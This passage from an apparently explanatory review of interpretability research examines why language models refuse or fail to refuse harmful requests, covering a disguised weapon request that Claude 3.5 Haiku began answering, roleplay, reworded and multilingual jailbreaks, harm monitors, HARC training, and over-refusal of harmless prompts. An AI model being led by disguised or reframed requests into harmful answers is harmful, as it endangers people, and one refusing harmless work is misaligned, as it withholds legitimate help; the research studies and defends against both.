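The disguised request hid the weapon's name in a simple code, so the model had to work out the name before it could answer. It began its reply by writing the name correctly. This makes it look as though the model had understood the request and decided to comply anyway.

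The graph suggests that separate groups of features each computed part of the name and raised the scores of outputs containing that part. The full name scored highest because every group raised its score. Lindsey and colleagues found no point before the output at which the model combined the parts into a representation of the weapon. The model's mistakes fit this explanation. It almost always got the beginning of the name right but got the ending wrong roughly 10% of the time.

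No layer comes after the output scores, so the model could not respond to the completed name until the next pass. At this stage, the topic was missing information for the decision to refuse, because no hidden state held it in a form that the harmful-request features could respond to. The network had the parts of the name but had not joined them. The same error can therefore count as missing information or as an integration failure, depending on which pieces a researcher starts from.

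A probe trained to identify the weapon could have hidden this failure by putting the parts of the name together itself.

### The topic and the request stay separate

Once the model had written the weapon's name, every layer processed the name as part of the text. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions became active, but the features for making the weapon did not. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals responded at the name, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak levels on the direct request.

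The model then began its answer by restating what the user wanted to do. According to the graph, these words came mainly from features for giving instructions, copying earlier text and following grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. Once the restatement had put the verb and the weapon's name close together, the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level on the direct request. The model had joined the two pieces by writing them out, as it can in a chain of thought, but by then it had already started to comply.

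Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model's attention heads failed to combine information about the weapon with information about the request. To test this, they switched on one of the features for making the weapon at the position where the name first appeared, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. This activated the harmful-request features, and the model could now refuse immediately. The probability that its next word would be "I" rose to about 85%.

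They compared this with features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts. Amplifying these features across a range of strengths never made refusal the most likely outcome. Even at 50 times a feature's reference activation, it raised the probability of refusal from almost zero to at most 6%, although it sometimes led the model to refuse before the end of the sentence.

This comparison is the best evidence that the model had failed to join the topic with the request, because making the topic stronger did little, while supplying the combination had a large effect. It makes sense that the topic alone has little effect, since a model that refused whenever someone mentioned the weapon could not help a person who had found one.

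The test still leaves other explanations open. A feature at ten times its later strength is far outside its normal range. The feature for making the weapon also feeds the harmful-request features, so amplifying it enough might cause a refusal in almost any conversation. Researchers could check this by amplifying it to the same strength in a harmless request. They could also amplify an unrelated harm feature in the disguised request to see whether the particular combination matters.

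### Commitment to a sentence

After the model had restated the request, it represented the topic and the request together. Even so, the probability that it would break off and refuse was only about 5%. The odds of refusing depend on how far the score of the refusing word is above or below the combined scores of its competitors. A probability of 5% corresponds to

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -2.9$$

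so the refusing word's score would have had to be 2.9 points higher to make refusal as likely as continuing. The harm signal could influence the output at this stage, but other signals outweighed it.

After one more word, the model still avoided complying within the same sentence in about 30% of its completions. Once it had begun to give details, the need to stay grammatical and consistent made it unlikely to stop. Lindsey and colleagues examined the likely continuations at several points and found a probability above 99% that it would continue the answer. On the same scale, this puts refusal at least 4.6 points behind.

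The refusal came at the start of the next sentence, where features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to favour the word "However". The researchers tested this by setting the new-sentence features to zero. When they held attention fixed, the model mostly skipped "However" and refused directly, but when they let attention change in response, it continued to comply. The new-sentence features therefore seem to help the model refuse mainly by changing what its attention heads attend to, which the graph does not trace.

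Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the failure partly to a conflict between grammatical coherence and safety, and says the model recognised the dangerous request well before it could change course. This account fits the later part of the model's sentence. But in the full study, the model did not connect the topic with the request until it had restated the request, so grammar cannot explain why the harmful answer began.

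Slight variations of the prompt also made the model refuse with high probability at the point where it usually continued.

### A similar disguise that the model refused

A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a similar request with a simpler disguise. The model refused it immediately. The researchers had chosen it as an intermediate case, expecting the model to come closer to complying than it did with the direct request. They present the work as preliminary.

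This time, the model put the name together before it replied. Features for the weapon activated harmful-request features, which led to a refusal. But the researchers found no active features that seemed specific to making the weapon, and the word "make" had only a weak influence. These findings are hard to reconcile with the March study, where the model did not refuse until it had joined the topic with the request.

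If the word "make" had little influence, replacing it should not change the response. The researchers asked how to detect the weapon instead of how to make it, and the model refused again. Its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. The table compares this reply with the model's responses to the other versions of the request.

| How the weapon's name appears | Asked how to make it | Asked how to detect it |
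|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
| Disguise from March | Began to answer, then refused | Answered |
| Disguise from April | Refused | Refused |

When the name appeared normally, the model's response depended on what the user wanted to do, but with the April disguise it did not. The model refused even an otherwise ordinary question about detecting the weapon when the name was disguised this way. It seems to have reacted to the disguised name itself, or to something that came with it.

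The graph does not show the cause. One feature for the weapon appeared to promote several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the normally written question about detection, which the model answered. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the disguised name resembled jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature to confirm this.

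The researchers were better able to explain why the reply wrongly described the user as wanting to make the weapon. Once the reply had begun as a refusal, the sentence had to name something to refuse, and making the weapon was a plausible choice. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the same sentence went on to mention detection, which was what the user had asked about. When they suppressed the features for saying the weapon's name, the sentence named a different kind of request that the model normally refuses. The need to finish a sentence grammatically can therefore keep a model from abandoning a mistaken refusal, just as it can with a harmful answer.

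The April results show that the model could refuse without the combined feature. This is consistent with the finding that switching on the feature could produce a refusal in the March case, but it weakens the claim that the feature's absence explains the March failure. The March disguise may also have failed to trigger whatever made the model refuse the April one. If so, supplying either the feature or that other trigger might have produced a refusal, and a test that supplies only one of them cannot show which absence caused the failure.

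They also show that a model can correctly refuse a request without having combined its parts. Someone who saw only the refusal to explain how to make the weapon might think the model had understood the disguised request. Its response to the harmless version shows that it hadn't taken the verb into account. This test doesn't require access to the hidden states, because it only changes one piece of the request and checks whether the response changes accordingly.

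### What the graphs leave out

In the March account, the main failure is in attention, the part of the model that attribution graphs explain least. A graph can show what information moved between two positions, but not why an attention head attended to one position rather than another. In the steering test, the combined feature produced a refusal only when the researchers allowed attention to change, so part of its effect ran through steps that the graph omits.

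Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill part of this gap. They write the hidden states at the two positions as sums of features, so that a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position that receives information, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those of a feature at the position it might receive information from. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how well the two features match. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the heads that fetched the answer responded to features that marked an option as correct.

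The same analysis could show which features normally make a model connect a weapon with a request to make it, and whether the disguise weakened that match. But a head also divides its attention among competing positions, and Kamath and colleagues cannot yet automatically find what keeps it from attending to a particular one.

Attribution graphs also show only active features, so the graph could not show which of millions of inactive features should have responded. The researchers found candidates by comparing the disguised request with the direct one. They face the same problem in their study of invented answers, where they need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

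Errors are likely to be especially large for disguised requests, because they look unlike most of the transcoder's training text. The model refused another disguised request, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes.

The feature labels can also be wrong. The March account depends on distinguishing features for a weapon from features for making it. In April, the researchers found that some features appeared to be about making the weapon only because their example texts were too narrow. One responded more strongly to a username containing the weapon's name, and to a question about what that name means in slang, than to a request for instructions. The researchers had used a different set of texts to label the features in their graphs, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

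Even with accurate labels, the simplified model may not work the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers also typically tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which can make a mechanism look more important than it is, as with the best patch in two-hop questions.

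The delayed refusal is also a single case, which the researchers chose because they could learn something from it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their case studies as evidence that a mechanism can occur, and they do not estimate how often it does.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can look for similar mechanisms in open models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) does this for a study of rhyming poems that appeared in the same paper as the refusal study. It notes that the poetry study gives no numerical steering strength, though the refusal study does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through a model's own neurons, which avoids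 the errors that a transcoder introduces.

With either approach, researchers could extend the table above to many topics, using harmful and harmless versions of each request and presenting each topic in several ways. If the model often answers harmful requests because it fails to join the topic with the request, the strength of the combined features should predict which harmful requests it answers, including ones the researchers did not use to find those features.

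## Harm that is recognised without leading to refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the disguised weapon request only after it had begun to answer. Other models recognise a harmful request before they write anything and still comply. To find such cases, researchers have to measure recognition separately from refusal, which is difficult because the two nearly always occur together.

### A direction that controls refusal

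In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in many open chat models. They computed it by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies, including *HARC*, compute their directions the same way.

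The models refused the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so the subtraction mixes whatever marks a request as harmful with whatever leads to a refusal. Jayabahu's probe had the same problem when it was trained only on ally trials, where the truth and the required answer were identical. Researchers still often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

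In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because chat software puts the request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after it to mark the end of the user's turn. The model can use the full request at either position, but it may stop refusing a harmful request if the closing template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

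At each position, the hidden states for requests that a model handled correctly formed two clusters, one for harmful requests it refused and one for harmless requests it accepted. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster was closer to the hidden states for requests the model handled incorrectly.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
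|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Refuses a harmless request | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

The hidden states group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model is about to refuse at the end of the prompt. In the bottom row, the model represents the request as harmless but still refuses it, which is the reverse of a jailbreak.

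The difference between the cluster centres at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the prompt gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, or roughly 84 degrees. However, the separation depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* finds that the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and diverge in the late layers.

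### Reply inversion

Pushing the hidden states along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply inversion task. They follow each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which "Certainly" signals agreement to a harmless request and "No" signals refusal of a harmful one.

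| Request | Without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (pushed towards harmful) | "No" |
| Something harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (pushed towards harmless) | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction reverses the model's judgement in both rows. Steering towards refusal produces "No" even for the harmful request, although this answer means that the request is safe. If the refusal direction represented a judgement of harm, steering along it should have made "Certainly" more likely. But "No" is an answer here, not a refusal to reply. The refusal direction may therefore promote words that often begin refusals more than it represents a decision to refuse.

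The result has replicated in one model but not in another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the task with similar directions. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards harmfulness reversed 33% of its replies. Steering Llama 3.1 8B the same way first reversed 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter test that matched the steering strength and compared the harmfulness direction with random ones.

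### Does the harm signal cause refusal?

If harm and refusal have separate representations, refusal might not depend on the harm signal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated features shared by all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as features for particular harms.

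They then set the harm features to a negative multiple of their normal activation and measured how far the refusal features fell:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the activation of the refusal features at the closing template tokens. The suppression was 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger sets of random features. So the harm features help activate the refusal features. Pushing features below zero, as this and other experiments do, may exaggerate the size of the effect.

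Yeo and colleagues also studied harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They compared each one with an openly harmful version that the model refused. When the rewording succeeded, refusal features were 40% weaker in Llama, but harm features were only 10% weaker. We would expect this if Llama recognised the harm but this recognition did not lead to refusal. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% weaker and harm features 49% weaker, so recognition had partly failed too.

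### Measuring how much of the signal reaches the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured where the signal weakens when a harmful request appears inside a roleplay. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. At each layer, they computed the contrast between the two versions, again as a difference between average hidden states.

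Let $r$ be this contrast when the requests appear on their own, and $\delta$ the contrast when they appear inside the roleplay. The researchers measured how much of the original contrast survives with

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Harmfulness retention is the score at the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer is the score at the template tokens just before the answer.

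Suppose the hidden states have only two numbers. At the request, the original contrast is $r = (3, 4)$ and the roleplay contrast is $\delta = (4, 2)$, so harmfulness retention is

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 2 \times 4}{3^2 + 4^2} = \frac{20}{25} = 0.8$$

Just before the answer, $r = (4, 3)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$, so refusal transfer is $3/25 = 0.12$. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones within the request, but little of that distinction remains where the answer begins.

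In the late layers of three models, harmfulness retention was about 0.75–0.80 for requests that the models stopped refusing under roleplay, while refusal transfer was about 0.09–0.14. For requests that the models still refused, refusal transfer was about 0.26–0.30. The models could therefore refuse with less than a third of the usual contrast, which suggests that refusal depends on whether the signal passes a threshold.

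The score can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it turns:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert} \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two contrasts. In Gemma 2 9B, the contrast just before the answer was about 25% of its original length, and refusal transfer was 0.114. This implies a cosine of about 0.46, so most of the loss came from shrinkage, but the contrast also turned by about 60 degrees.

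High retention at the request is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because the harmful and harmless versions contain different words. Some contrast would remain at those words even if the model had stopped judging whether the request was harmful. For the models other than Gemma, the plain prompts included a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, so the roleplay was not the only difference between them.

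To test whether the weakened contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added $r - \delta$ to the hidden states just before the answer. At full strength, this restores the average contrast to $r$. At some layers and strengths, the models refused every request that the roleplay had led them to answer. But the researchers used the same requests to build and test these edits, and treated the search as exploratory.

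Similar edits on separate requests also increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. One edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. If an edit makes the model refuse almost anything, the increase in refusals does not show that the harm signal influenced the decision.

### The same harm in several languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language. It may not recognise the harm in that language, or it may recognise the harm without refusing. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined this in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages.

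A harmfulness direction was computed for English and for each of five Indian languages, using translations of the same 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In a middle layer, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. A probe identified the language of the request 99.6% of the time in an early layer but only 40% in this middle layer, compared with 17% for guessing. The harm signal is therefore nearly independent of language in the middle of the network.

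The direction that distinguished refusals from compliant answers was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and became prominent only in late layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap is not a failure to detect harm, and suggest that the late layers may cause it. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised feedforward networks, called experts. In the middle layer, 5 to 7 of the 10 experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top 10 for each Indian language, compared with at most 2 in the last layer.

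Kompella and Mahajan also steered the model along the harmfulness direction while it wrote replies in the Indian languages. It then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% when steered along a random direction of the same size. It also refused 4% of the harmless requests. They had to steer at every token the model wrote, because the effect on refusal words faded within a few layers during a single pass.

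Restoring refusal by strengthening the harm signal complicates the paper's conclusion, because the original signal may simply have been too weak. The high cosine similarities don't rule this out, because they ignore the lengths of the vectors. The difference vector between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Probes for harm were also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Sarvam-30B recognises harm in all six languages, but apparently less strongly in some.

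Smaller models may not understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four languages with less training data. A model that cannot understand a harmful request is missing the information needed to recognise the harm. Failing to understand can also make a model look safer than it is. Among 200 of these models' harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were real refusals, while 51.5% avoided the required language or failed to produce a proper answer.

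### When recognition itself fails

Jailbreaks that look alike from the outside can affect the harm signal differently. *HARC* compared three jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring both directions in a late layer before the model began its answer.

| What the jailbreak changed | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The framing around the request | Present | Suppressed |
| The wording of the request | Suppressed | Present |
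| The format of the request | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the change of framing fits the pattern of recognised harm that does not lead to refusal. With the other two, the model did not register the request as harmful before it answered. The change of wording is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Either this signal is not always enough to produce a refusal, or the measured direction misses part of what determines one.

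The harm signal appeared or returned while the model was writing, and became strong after changes of framing or wording and moderate after a change of format. By then the model's input included its own harmful text, so it may have recognised the harm in the answer without recognising it in the request. *HARC* also built the direction for this stage by comparing harmful and harmless answers, so it may partly track the text's content. *Bleeding Pathways* describes a different problem, in which the separation between harmful and harmless hidden states fades during the answer. Strengthening that separation midway through the answer made nine types of jailbreak much less successful.

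It is unclear how well these patterns apply to other models, even closely related ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that small models given the same data and safety training were vulnerable to noticeably different prompts when they came from different pretraining runs.

#### Harmful meaning or harmful wording

A harm probe may respond to how a request is worded. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of seven models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data, but they missed most harmful requests from other datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar requests.

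The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier classified only 20.6% of these requests as harmless, because it had learned to associate a style of instruction with harm. After the researchers paraphrased the harmless requests, it classified 96.0% correctly.

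This shows that such classifiers are unreliable, but the models may still represent harm in a way the classifiers missed because the training data did not separate harmful content from its usual phrasing. Zhao and colleagues' results are some evidence against the idea that the models track only wording, since harmless requests that were refused fell closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also finds that harm probes do better than keywords on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

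### More than one kind of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous had a cosine similarity of −0.06.

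Yet steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or said it was only a machine. Joad and colleagues found some features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few, which may explain why different directions have similar effects. In Llama, removing the safety direction left many refusals in place, so other routes to refusal probably remained.

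Reblitz-Richardson asked what information a model uses when deciding whether to refuse. The experiment tested OLMo 3 7B on 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying hidden states from one request to the other changed both the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. The researcher then copied only the part of each state that lay along a few directions for moral content.

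With 16 such directions, the copy reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harmfulness direction reproduced more of the effect on refusal, 33%. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and leave most of its moral knowledge unused. But with so few pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

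In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas the same operation barely changed OLMo's accuracy. The separation between recognising harm and refusing is therefore sharper in some models than in others.

Training may explain why a model can recognise harm without refusing. In OLMo, the moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, but the direction that controls refusal after safety training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning connects refusal to harms the model already knows from pretraining. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using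 a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a model could still detect and explain harm after the removal of weights it needs to write harmful content. This is further evidence that writing, detecting and explaining harmful content do not all depend on the same weights.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can also have different causes. A model might refuse a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, because the word "kill" wrongly sets off the harm signal. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues describe, the model represents the request as harmless but refuses it anyway.

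*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to safety training. A harmful training example contains ordinary wording as well as harmful content, and the model can learn to refuse in response to either. The researchers isolated the ordinary wording by removing the openly harmful words from training examples. Harmless requests that the models refused had hidden states closer to those of the remaining wording than harmless requests they accepted did. This result does not show whether the wording sets off a false harm signal or leads directly to refusal.

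In current commercial systems, refusals don't always come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A separate input classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused 73.7% of the apparent over-refusal, and those blocks are not evidence of how the model connects harm with refusal.

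### Reading the harm signal directly

Zhao and colleagues built an outside monitor, Latent Guard, that acts on the harm signal even when the model does not. It checks whether the hidden state at the end of the request is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

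Every prompt in that comparison was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. False alarms matter just as much. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 75 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then raises 495 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms are correct. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and report that Latent Guard was especially good at identifying them. But other harm probes often flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so an operator would still need to measure false alarms on real traffic.

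Harm may also be easier to detect from several layers together. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* introduces HERALD, a monitor that classifies a request by how the harm signal rises and falls across all the model's layers. On jailbreak prompts, it achieved an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best dedicated guard model. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

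### Training harm and refusal to move together

*HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is also the name of a training method that tries to repair the model itself. For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. Training reduces the loss

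$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both signals should reach. If $m = 0.3$, a jailbreak with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$ has a loss of $0 + 0.4$. The harm signal is already strong enough, so all the pressure falls on refusal. For a harmless request, the loss instead pushes both signals down to zero or below:

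$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, since the harm signal sometimes appears only there. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalises changes in its replies to harmless ones. The two signals move together because training raises both for harmful requests and lowers both for harmless ones, although the coupling loss does not make either signal depend directly on the other.

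The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Attack success is the average over four types of jailbreak, and XSTest and CoCoNot test for over-refusal.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
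| Llama 3.1 8B | *HARC* | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | *HARC* | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Ordinary refusal training made both models safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. *HARC* reduced attack success further with little or no increase in over-refusal. We would expect this if the method links refusal more closely to recognised harm instead of making the model more cautious in general.

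*HARC* helped least with jailbreaks that changed the request's format, where the harm signal had been missing before the answer. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. According to the paper, the method can strengthen an existing harm signal but can't easily create one. The model needs to learn to recognise the harm in these prompts before linking it to refusal can help.

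Jailbreaks that changed the wording fit this explanation less well. They had also suppressed the harm signal before the answer, yet *HARC* reduced their success rate in Llama from 47.0% to 6.0%. Ordinary refusal training reduced it to 4.7%, so the improvement does not depend on coupling the two directions. A drop in attack success alone therefore can't show whether the model had already recognised the harm.

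Someone with access to the weights can also undo *HARC* by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. Zhao and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned ordinary chat models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal barely changed. A monitor that reads this signal could therefore keep working after the model stops refusing, but only if whoever runs the model leaves the monitor on.

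## Correct answers that are encoded but not given

Recognising a harmful request without refusing it is one case of a wider problem. Sometimes a probe can read the right answer from a model's hidden states, but the model gives a different one. The amount of information lost between the hidden states and the output is hard to measure, because a probe and a model can score differently for reasons unrelated to what the model holds.

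### Multiple-choice questions

Park and colleagues looked for this loss in eleven sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the two probes described earlier, they call the one for the correct option the knowledge probe and the one for the model's choice the prediction probe. Both read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The knowledge–prediction gap is the mismatch between the knowledge probe's answers and the model's. The researchers measured it as a difference in accuracy, as the share of questions on which probe and model pick the same option, and as a divergence between their probabilities:

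$$D(p_M \,\|\, p_K) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_M(i)\,\log\frac{p_M(i)}{p_K(i)}$$

Here $p_M(i)$ and $p_K(i)$ are the probabilities that the model and the knowledge probe give to option $i$ of $k$. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match. It can be large even when both give the same option the highest probability, if one gives it a much higher probability than the other does.

The gap depended heavily on the kind of question. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the probe was 21.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B and 19.6 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. On tests of factual knowledge, the probe's advantage ranged from −0.6 to 3.4 points, so it revealed little information that the models did not already express.

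In grade-school maths, the probe was only slightly more accurate than the models, but it picked the same option as Qwen on just 60.3% of the problems and the same option as Llama on 53.7%. Qwen chose the correct option for 47.8% of the problems and the probe for 50.3%, so when the two disagreed, the probe was wrong nearly as often as Qwen. When Qwen could write out its own answer, it solved 91.6%. The hidden state probably did not contain the answer to most of the problems Qwen got wrong in the multiple-choice test, because the model had not yet computed it.

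#### Aligning the two subspaces

For $k$ options, each probe has $k$ directions, one per option. An option's score is how far the hidden state extends along its direction, and the probe's answer is the option with the highest score. Park and colleagues call the space spanned by the knowledge probe's directions the knowledge subspace, and the space spanned by the prediction probe's directions the prediction subspace. The same hidden state can give option B the highest score in one subspace and option A the highest score in the other.

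Their correction, KAPPA, changes the hidden state as little as possible while making the prediction scores $s_P$ equal to a multiple $\alpha$ of the knowledge scores $s_K$:

$$h' = h + W_P\,(W_P^{\top} W_P)^{-1}\,(\alpha\, s_K - s_P)$$

The columns of $W_P$ are the prediction probe's directions. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the hidden state is $(2, -1)$. The first number is the model's score for A over B, and the second is the knowledge probe's score for A over B. The model would therefore choose A, although the knowledge probe scores B higher. With $\alpha = 1$, KAPPA changes the state to $(-1, -1)$, and the model chooses B.

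In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 30 when KAPPA edited one layer and 10 when it edited several. With $\alpha = 30$, the first number in the example would become −30, so even a slight preference in the probe overrides a strong one in the model. At these settings, KAPPA nearly replaces the model's answer with the probe's.

The researchers edited one, three or six layers, and the table shows how much of the difference in accuracy the best of the three edits recovered.

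| Model and test | Model alone | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Share of difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, age stereotypes | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, age stereotypes | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 25% |
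| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 47.8% | 49.6% | 50.3% | 72% |

Choosing the best result makes these shares look larger. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy with KAPPA ranged from 65.5% to 73.5% depending on the number of layers, and no single layer count was best throughout.

The knowledge subspace mostly didn't work on new kinds of question, which suggests that it doesn't represent what a model takes to be true in general. Subspaces from one test gave limited gains on another, and the successful transfers were usually between similar tests. KAPPA also had little effect when the model wrote its own answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% in maths.

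The probes may therefore have learned about each test as well as about the model. In the questions about stereotypes, the right answer is often "undetermined", because the text doesn't say which person did something. The model chose this option 13–27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that models prefer to give a definite answer. But the probe for age stereotypes could also have learned to look for the "undetermined" option from its 8,832 labelled training examples, while the model was given only the question.

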